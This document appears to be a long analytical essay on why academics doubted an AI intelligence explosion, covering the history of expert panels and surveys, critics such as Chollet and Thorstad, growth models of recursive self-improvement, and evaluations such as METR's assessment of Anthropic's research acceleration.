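Chalmers complained in 2010 that academics had neglected the singularity, although a panel of 25 leading AI researchers had just spent several months discussing it and other subjects. His complaint is fairer as a description of published work, since the panel produced a short summary and Chalmers wanted the kind of detailed argument that academics give to other important questions. He thought the singularity deserved this even if the chance of it was small, because its consequences would be enormous and because it raises old philosophical problems about minds, values and personal identity.

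The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* then invited replies to Chalmers' paper and published 26 contributions in 2012. One was from Drew McDermott, who had warned in 1984 of an AI winter and now disputed Chalmers' argument. Many academics evidently had something to say about an intelligence explosion once an eminent philosopher had raised it and a journal had offered them space. They may have been silent earlier partly because they had nowhere suitable to publish. But many of the contributors were philosophers or had already written about the subject, so the symposium is weaker evidence about machine-learning researchers.

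### The argument over *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's 2014 book brought the explosion argument to a much larger audience, and academics who disliked it said so openly. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi accepted that machines were becoming much better than people at particular jobs, but called true AI "utterly implausible". Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI's panel and was by then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

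The most prominent academic on the other side was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had co-written the standard AI textbook. In 2015 Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark published a list of research priorities in the AAAI's magazine, and thousands of people signed an open letter in support. The list includes research on whether an intelligence explosion is possible. To justify this, the three quoted both the 2009 panel's scepticism and its view that more research would be valuable.

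Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, known as AI100, published its first report in September 2016. Horvitz had founded the study, partly to continue the work of the 2009 panel, and five of the report's 17 authors had been on that panel. The report found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humanity, and called it unlikely that anyone would soon develop machines with long-term goals of their own.

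The report was about how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030, in areas such as transport, health care and education. That scope left little room for an intelligence explosion, which most researchers at the time would have expected much later, if at all. Someone could agree with every sentence of the report and still think an explosion likely by 2060. But newspapers and officials were more likely to remember its reassuring conclusion than the period it applied to.

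The next AI100 report, in 2021, said more about general abilities. It described significant advances in meta-learning, which it defined as methods for "improving the machine-learning process itself". Meta-learning is a modest form of AI improving AI, but few people would consider it a disreputable topic. Researchers could apparently write quite freely about the first steps of recursive self-improvement, as long as they used a technical name and made no claim about where it would lead.

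### What the experts believed in 2016

Later in September 2016, Oren Etzioni, who had served on both the AAAI and AI100 panels, tried to settle what experts thought. He had sent a survey to 193 AAAI Fellows, researchers whom the society honours for their achievements, and 80 replied. He asked when they expected superintelligence, which he defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

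| When they expected superintelligence | Share of the 80 Fellows |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that 92.5 per cent of the Fellows considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. In his headline, he made the stronger claim that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

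Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Someone who was very worried about superintelligence but expected it in 30 years would have had to tick "more than 25 years". Dafoe and Russell preferred the survey by Bostrom and Müller, in which more than half of the respondents said there was at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity.

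Dafoe and Russell had the stronger case, because Etzioni's data did not support his headline. His survey is still useful as evidence of what senior researchers thought in private. Respondents could remain anonymous, though 44 per cent gave their names, including Geoffrey Hinton. Twenty Fellows said that superintelligence would never arrive, and only six expected it within 25 years. The AAAI's 2009 panel, drawn from the same senior circle, had expressed similar doubts in public. Public and private opinion seem to have matched at that level of the profession, so there is little sign that eminent researchers were hiding a belief in rapid progress. The survey can't show whether students felt equally free to say what they thought.

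The debate had become less one-sided by the time the AAAI held another such panel. AAAI (2025) lists at least seven members who had also served in 2009, including Horvitz, Selman and Etzioni, but this time Russell was on the panel too. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) was one of the report's 17 topics. It was also the subject of the members' first public discussion afterwards, in which Horvitz and Russell took part, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). Press coverage focused mostly on the report's survey, in which most respondents doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. The 2009 panel had offered hardly any reasons, but the 2025 report gave technical reasons for such doubts, among them weak long-term planning and memory, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* points out.

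### The critics' case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton published the most influential recent alternative, "AI as Normal Technology", in April 2025. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word did not mean unimportant. They distinguished inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from people and organisations adopting those products. They argued that adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and because people are rightly careful with new technology where mistakes can kill. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

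They also rejected the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which AI will pass people and keep going. In their view, the important thing is power, the ability to change the world, which people have always increased by using tools. They expected much of human work to shift towards supervising and controlling AI. On this account, governments should concentrate on making society resilient to misuse and accidents rather than on preparing for a sudden explosion.

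The slow spread of AI through hospitals and factories is a better argument against sudden effects on society than against an intelligence explosion inside AI companies. A company can give a new model to its own researchers on the day it finishes training, without waiting for customers to adopt it. But Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that research also depends on contact with the outside world, and that better methods alone do not give anyone much power over that world.

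Other critics object to AGI as a goal because scientists disagree about what intelligence and generality are, so, they argue, nobody can tell whether research is moving towards it. They also worry that a single target pushes everyone towards the same methods and encourages exaggerated claims. Nilsson recounts that Pat Hayes and Ken Ford rejected human-level AI as a goal before the current boom, partly because programs already outperformed people at many things and partly because "human cognition is not in short supply".

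The linguist Emily Bender goes further, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term "AI" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. She also traces how people have used the idea to allocate resources. If she is right, it makes little sense to ask whether "AI" will improve itself, because the word covers many systems with little in common. Several critics add that talk of all-powerful machines helps companies raise money and distracts from the harm their products already do.

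This last argument changes how discussing an intelligence explosion might harm an academic's reputation. In 2009 the risk was seeming too influenced by science fiction. An academic who raises the subject now may also seem to be repeating a company's advertising, which could put off colleagues who would not have minded the association with science fiction.

The critics make these arguments under their own names and in reputable venues. Kapoor was still a doctoral student when "AI as Normal Technology" appeared. He and Narayanan both contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led, so the two sides still work together.

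### What changed in 2026

In 2026 the subject appeared in venues that academics take seriously. In March *Science* published "Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion". The organisers of ICLR's workshop named it "AI with Recursive Self-Improvement", after the mechanism rather than the explosion, so researchers could present technical work there without taking a position on how far self-improvement would go.

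The largest public statement of the year, "Pacing the Frontier", came from company employees, who warned that AI might start to improve too fast for people to understand or control. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the automation of AI research. The signatories included chief scientists and founders of several of the leading companies. Field counted 1,224 signatories in August. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the number at about 1,337 in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*, perhaps because more people had signed by then.

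Anthropic and OpenAI both formally endorsed the statement, so their researchers could take this view publicly at little personal risk because they were agreeing with their employer. The letter was for employees, so it is not evidence of what academics think.

Academics were much more prominent in September, when *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argued that an explosion was possible and that governments should urgently prepare for one. At least 12 of its 22 authors worked at universities, including Hinton, Bengio, Dawn Song of Berkeley and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Others worked at companies, including Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In Axios, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) described the paper as a warning from some of the world's foremost researchers.

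Horvitz was also an author, as was Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, another member of the 2009 panel. Horvitz had reported the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and its plan to reassure the public. Seventeen years later, he was helping to warn governments about one. He need not have been hiding his views in 2009, when AI could do almost none of its own research. The progress since then would be a good reason for a scientist to change his mind, and some of the panel had already wanted research on the subject.

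The paper also does not prove that academics in general had changed their minds. Seven of its 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Song and McIlraith, had already signed a 2024 article in *Science* about extreme risks from AI. A few dozen well-known people can keep issuing statements while most of their colleagues say nothing.

Other professors have been more guarded. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, said that anyone with a firm timetable seemed to him "deluded or selling something". But he noted that some of the boldest ideas about AI from 10 or 15 years ago had proved correct, and that many company leaders believed they were close to self-improving systems. He took the possibility seriously, discussed at length what might go wrong, and did not seem nervous about the subject in the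 interview.

In November the psychologist Steven Pinker and several Nobel laureates and Fields medallists signed a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement. The signatories also wanted to curb the company's political influence, according to *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), an account by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Some may have signed mainly for that reason, so their signatures are poor evidence that they expect an intelligence explosion. They do show that eminent scholars are now willing to be publicly associated with the term "recursive self-improvement".

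### Who can afford to speak

Most of the academics who have publicly taken an intelligence explosion seriously risked little professionally by doing so. Hinton and Barto are emeritus professors in their late seventies. Nilsson and McCarthy were in their sixties or older when they complained about the field's lack of ambition, and Russell had tenure and a famous textbook. This fits the idea that speaking publicly is risky for other academics.

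However, the sceptics in the public record are mostly senior too. The AAAI chose eminent people for its panels. Organisers of open letters look for names that journalists will recognise, and newspapers would report the Turing Award winners who signed, not the doctoral students. The public record would therefore look much the same whether students were afraid to speak or merely unknown. For example, David Krueger argued with his supervisor about AI risk as a student in Montreal, but only on his research group's mailing list.

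Many academics were evidently willing to work on the risks of advanced AI once they no longer depended on ordinary grant panels for funding. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute used a donation from Elon Musk to fund research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 received grants worth about $7 million in total. The following year, Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to a new centre at Berkeley under Russell.

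The applications don't show how many of these academics had been avoiding the subject out of fear. A professor with little interest in AI risk might apply because grants are scarce, and most of the projects were not about an intelligence explosion. Outside funding can also cause concerned academics to be overrepresented in the public record. If a foundation mainly supports people who take the danger seriously, they will have more students, conferences and press officers than equally qualified colleagues who do not.

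Expressing doubt about AI can also hurt a researcher's reputation. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, Danilo Campos warned that critics who call AI useless lose all credibility with people whose own experience of the tools proves them wrong. His warning applies to sweeping dismissals. Someone can use AI every day and still doubt that its progress will compound, but listeners may not distinguish that doubt from a dismissal. A professor who confidently said in 2023 that AI would never do serious mathematics will find it harder to get people to listen to a careful argument about diminishing returns.

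In the best-known case of a critic facing consequences, Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper she had written with Bender and others about the dangers of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper was not about an intelligence explosion, but the case shows that an AI company may be a worse place than a university to raise doubts about the company's main product.

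Scepticism about an intelligence explosion seems to bring academics at least as many rewards as penalties. *Time* magazine put Narayanan and Kapoor on its 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. No academic appears to have publicly described losing a job or grant for either doubting or expecting one.

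## Whether the doubts are justified: growth models and tests

If the objections to an intelligence explosion are strong, they are enough to explain why academics are sceptical, and it is the confidence of company researchers that would need explaining. If the objections are weak, fear of ridicule and memories of past failures become more plausible causes of academic scepticism.

Models of how research effort turns into progress help show whether the doubts are justified, as do recent attempts to measure how much AI research AI systems can do. The failed forecasts of the 1960s are little help because they were about dates.

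### Chollet on intelligence and its environment

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made one of the best-known arguments against an intelligence explosion in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence does not reside in a brain alone, because what people can do also depends on their bodies, upbringing, tools and the knowledge earlier generations left them. He compared improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt while the rest of the production line stays the same.

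Chollet pointed out that most people with exceptionally high IQs lead fairly ordinary lives, and that nobody has single-handedly designed a mind better than their own. He thought civilisation as a whole makes such advances. Science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and better-trained scientists. Yet he thought it progressed at a roughly steady pace even as the number of researchers and their funding grew exponentially, because problems get harder and larger groups are harder to coordinate.

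This is a good argument against the idea that a lone machine could think its way to superintelligence. But a frontier company would run many copies of its best system and give them the code, records and computers that its human researchers use. Those copies would be more like Chollet's civilisation than his isolated genius. Brains also matter a great deal within a given environment, since a chimpanzee raised among books does not learn to design computers.

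Whether science progresses steadily depends partly on how one counts. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, which is steady progress measured in doublings but explosive progress measured in transistors. Chollet's strongest point is that some parts of the environment, such as the computers that run experiments, might not improve as fast as the AI. That could limit an intelligence explosion without making one impossible.

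### Thorstad on diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) gave a more detailed critique of the claim that self-improving AI would keep accelerating until it was far more intelligent than people. He argued that such a striking claim needs strong evidence. One of his main reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He also argued that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest improvements in what programs can do.

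Computer chips are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips took about 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. If chips had done the research themselves, and chips twice as dense had done twice as much of it, progress would have accelerated greatly even though ideas were getting harder to find.

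Chips are an unusually favourable case. For the whole US economy, Bloom's figures imply that doubling research effort brings only about a third of a doubling in productivity. His figures also count all research spending, including equipment. Chan and colleagues, who argued in September 2026 that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion, point out that counting labour alone gives lower returns. Thorstad is right that diminishing returns are common, but the outcome depends on how steep they are in AI research.

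Thorstad's point about computing power has a similar answer. A chess program's rating may rise by only a fixed amount each time its computing power doubles. But if AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI systems doing research, even if none of them is smarter.

His target is also more extreme than the event that worries Chan and colleagues, who define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less. That could happen even if AI progress then levelled off.

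### The growth model

Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which the software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns. If β is 1, a team of fixed size adds the same absolute amount of quality each year, so its percentage gains shrink as the software improves.

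Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run, so E grows in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Chan and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a constant percentage rate if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1.

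In this model, each doubling of A takes (1/2)^(λ−β) times as long as the previous one. Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of capability, measured by A, takes six months. If r is 1.2, each later doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If r is 0.8, each takes 1.15 times as long.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 6.9 months | 6 months | 5.2 months |
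| Fifth doubling | 10.4 months | 6 months | 3.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 20.9 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| All ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 121 months | 60 months | 35 months |

The three cases would be hard to tell apart early on, because their second doublings differ by less than two months and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. But by the tenth doubling, progress is about twelve times as fast in the right-hand column as in the left-hand one.

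The starting speed of one doubling every six months lies between two published figures. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the cost of training a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months.

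If r stays at 1.2, infinitely many doublings take only about 46 months in total, so A becomes infinite by then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes this literally, because the model would stop matching reality before that point. Even a tenfold acceleration would take about three and a half years in this example. It would also require the software to become 100,000 times better, and nobody knows whether it can improve that much.

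Chan and colleagues use more explosive values than the example, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. These make r about 1.4, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Because their β is so close to 1, an r of 1.2 would again make each doubling take 87 per cent as long as the last.

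A large burst of progress could happen even if r were below 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models generate, per day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. Those figures imply a workforce of 20 million, with a plausible range, by their estimate, of 2 million to 200 million. If AI systems as good as human experts cost no more to run than today's systems, a company with thousands of researchers would suddenly have the equivalent of millions. With r below 1, the acceleration would later fade, but perhaps only after several years' worth of progress.

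### How reliable the estimates of r are

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated these values from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so r could easily be below 1 in the first two subfields. An explosion is more likely than not on these estimates, but a sceptic's guess of 0.8 is also consistent with the data from those two subfields.

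Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. This leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work contributed to progress, which could make the estimates of r too high or too low. The amount of computing power used for AI also rose quickly during the same years. Some software improvements work well only on large systems, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on more hardware. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of computers.

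The λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. In the standard model, as Ord describes it, λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.4, progress would still accelerate, but more slowly, with each doubling taking 82 per cent as long as the last instead of 76 per cent.

Even the recent pace of software progress is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency improves between threefold and tenfold a year, although the lowest estimate covers only the main stage of training. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort triples each year, the lowest estimate gives an r of 1 and the highest gives about 2.1. Cunningham and colleagues say companies could help by publishing how much computing power they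 have used to train models since 2024.

A more basic problem is that A combines two kinds of improvement. Software can become cheaper to run, which allows more AI researchers, or it can become more capable, which makes each researcher better. Ord calls the first a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly argues that the standard models could underestimate the effect of more capable AI, because a million mediocre researchers might never replace one brilliant one. The models could also overestimate the effect of cheaper AI, if the extra researchers all get stuck on the same problem.

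### Computing power, data, difficult tasks and slow training

The model above leaves out everything that AI researchers need besides efficient software. The most important omission is probably computing power for experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its products. The rest went into experiments and other training.

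The evidence on whether computing power would prevent an explosion is mixed because nobody outside the companies knows how large an experiment has to be. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 experiments a month, and can trust an idea only after testing it at a fixed fraction of the size of its largest training run. A million AI researchers would choose the 100 tests more carefully, but they could not run any more of them. More efficient software would not allow more tests either, because it would also make the largest training run more powerful, and each test would still have to be the same fraction of that run's size. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion under these conditions.

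But small experiments may be enough. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might find better ways to do this. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace experimental computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote with others, calls their findings inconclusive.

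A shortage of training data is a less general obstacle. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, however, models can learn by attempting problems and checking the answers. Much AI research also allows quick checks, such as whether a change makes training cheaper. Biology often requires slow laboratory work, so AI might improve rapidly at AI research but more slowly at finding drugs.

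Some research tasks may also remain hard to automate. Suppose two stages of training each use half of a company's computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The whole process becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other stage hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven help to cause "growth spurts" that end unless AI learns to improve the other stage too. Tom Davidson and colleagues have shown mathematically that fast enough automation could still produce explosive growth, but their model includes improvements in hardware as well as software. There is little evidence about which tasks will remain hard to automate.

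Slow training runs are another obstacle, since the most advanced models can take three months or more to train. In the worked example with r at 1.2, the seventh doubling takes 2.6 months. Continuing at that pace would require shorter training runs, more progress in each run, or improvements to existing models between runs. Ord proves that capability cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time between generations shrinks towards zero. But even if it doesn't, years of progress could still fit into a few months.

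None of these obstacles clearly rules out an intelligence explosion, but they give sceptics good reason to expect a shorter or slower one than the simple model predicts.

### Whether AI progress is already self-sustaining

Cunningham and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, estimated how strongly AI now contributes to its own improvement. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI could keep progress accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. They calculated that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Engineers' reports suggest that the actual gain per point since the arrival of coding agents has been about 9 per cent.

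On this rough estimate, AI's contribution is about 60 per cent as strong as an explosion would require. AI could still make progress two and a half times as fast in the long run without starting an explosion, provided that its contribution did not become any stronger. Every 1 per cent improvement from other sources would lead to a further 0.6 per cent, then 0.36 per cent, and so on, for a total approaching 2.5 per cent.

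Cunningham and colleagues think the contribution has been getting stronger, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Engineers may also overestimate how much AI helps them, which would put the true figure below 9 per cent. An academic who says an explosion has not begun agrees with this estimate, as do Chan and colleagues.

### Tests of AI agents as researchers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., July 2026) suggests that AI agents were not yet able to do original research alone. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had studied in unpublished papers, so the agents could not have learned the answers from those papers. The agents wrote their own papers. Researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

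The agents did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both papers. Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure in the records of the agents' work. They found the same failures when they repeated the experiment with another model (GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra) and different supporting software. They concluded that agents can do the engineering in AI research but struggle with other critical parts. Members of the team recorded their predictions before the runs, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026).

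Two rejections are weak evidence by themselves. NeurIPS rejects about three papers in four, so two typical submissions by people would both be rejected more than half the time. The reviewers had also answered the same questions and might have been hard on approaches that differed from their own. One of them, Stephan Rabanser, belonged to the core team. Kapoor and Narayanan, who came up with the project, had argued in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI would change society gradually. However, the team published the reviews and the agents' records, so others can judge whether the criticisms were fair.

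AI systems have done better at other research tasks. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that produced a paper good enough to pass peer review at a conference workshop, though workshops can have lower standards than main conferences. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model after receiving fairly vague instructions. Training a model with known methods is probably much easier than inventing a better method. Many of the people Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI to be better at carrying out ideas than at having them.

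How much the failures matter therefore depends on where progress comes from. If it comes mostly from thousands of small engineering improvements, AI could speed it up greatly without having any new ideas. But if progress depends on a few new ideas, companies could automate nearly all their programming and still have to wait for people to come up with those ideas.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

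METR studied whether a company that uses AI heavily was making faster progress, not whether AI can do research alone. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

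METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but were very uncertain about this number. Researchers at Anthropic used AI mainly as an assistant, and METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

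In informal polls, employees thought the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them and because one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. The difference between 12 and 2 should make anyone cautious about relying on researchers' impressions of how much AI helps them.

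METR may have overestimated the acceleration, because the main index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. It may also have underestimated future progress, if further automation speeds up research again. METR's results are compatible with a scenario described by Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI improves rapidly at narrow tasks, including those needed for AI research, but much more slowly at work that matters to the wider economy.

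The finding is still good evidence that AI can make AI research substantially faster. METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. But a doubling is not evidence of an explosion, because AI could eventually more than double the pace of progress on its own even if its contribution were 60 per cent as strong as a self-sustaining acceleration requires.

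The result is also hard to dismiss as company hype. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking that AI research could accelerate substantially before full automation. METR later found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The nonprofit takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

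### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic could remove anything confidential from METR's report of about 100 pages. According to Mowshowitz, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. Those reasons are understandable, but the removals leave academics unable to examine the part of the argument that matters most.

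Outsiders mostly test models that the public can use, as Kirgis and colleagues did. METR's estimate of a 1.9-times acceleration included models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released, according to The Indian Express. An earlier estimate without the newest models was 1.7 times. An outsider's conclusions can therefore be right about the models tested but several months out of date, which matters a great deal when the question is whether progress has just sped up.

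Public substitutes for internal data can mislead people in the other direction. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Combined growth would accelerate even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic grew any faster than before, because OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, making Anthropic a larger part of the total.

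Company claims can be too vague for outsiders to use. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complained that Anthropic seemed to claim a fourfold productivity gain without explaining what it meant, and that almost nothing was public about the survey behind it. The writer studies AI risk and takes rapid acceleration seriously, but made much the same complaint a sceptical professor might.

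Some outsiders now have much better access. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessors have. They can publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. But a university researcher who wants to estimate r still lacks the necessary data. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much computing power companies use to run AI for research. They also want to know what share of technical advances AI produces.

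### How both groups can be reasonable

Two people can reason the same way and still disagree because they have seen different evidence. Suppose an academic and a company engineer both start by giving a 10 per cent chance that AI progress is compounding. The engineer sees internal results that are five times as likely if progress is compounding as if it is not, and should raise the estimate to about 36 per cent. The academic sees agents fail at original research in public tests, considers such failures half as likely if progress is compounding as if it is not, and should lower the estimate to about 5 per cent.

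If the academic then reads METR's public summary and judges it three times as likely if progress is compounding as if it is not, their estimate should rise to about 14 per cent. That is still far below the engineer's 36 per cent, although neither person has been careless or dishonest. The numbers are invented. The engineer's evidence is also not always better, because someone who feels 12 times as productive may be badly wrong about how much faster the company is moving.

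Even METR and Anthropic researchers who had seen the same internal data were unsure how to interpret it, according to Infobae. METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Full access would probably reduce the disagreement between academics and company researchers but would not end it.

The gap in access does not make every opinion reasonable. A professor who is certain that AI progress cannot compound needs stronger evidence than Chollet and Thorstad offer, because most of the published range for r lies above 1. An engineer who is certain that an explosion will follow full automation has to assume that small experiments will remain informative and that no important task will resist automation, and the published evidence does not establish either assumption.
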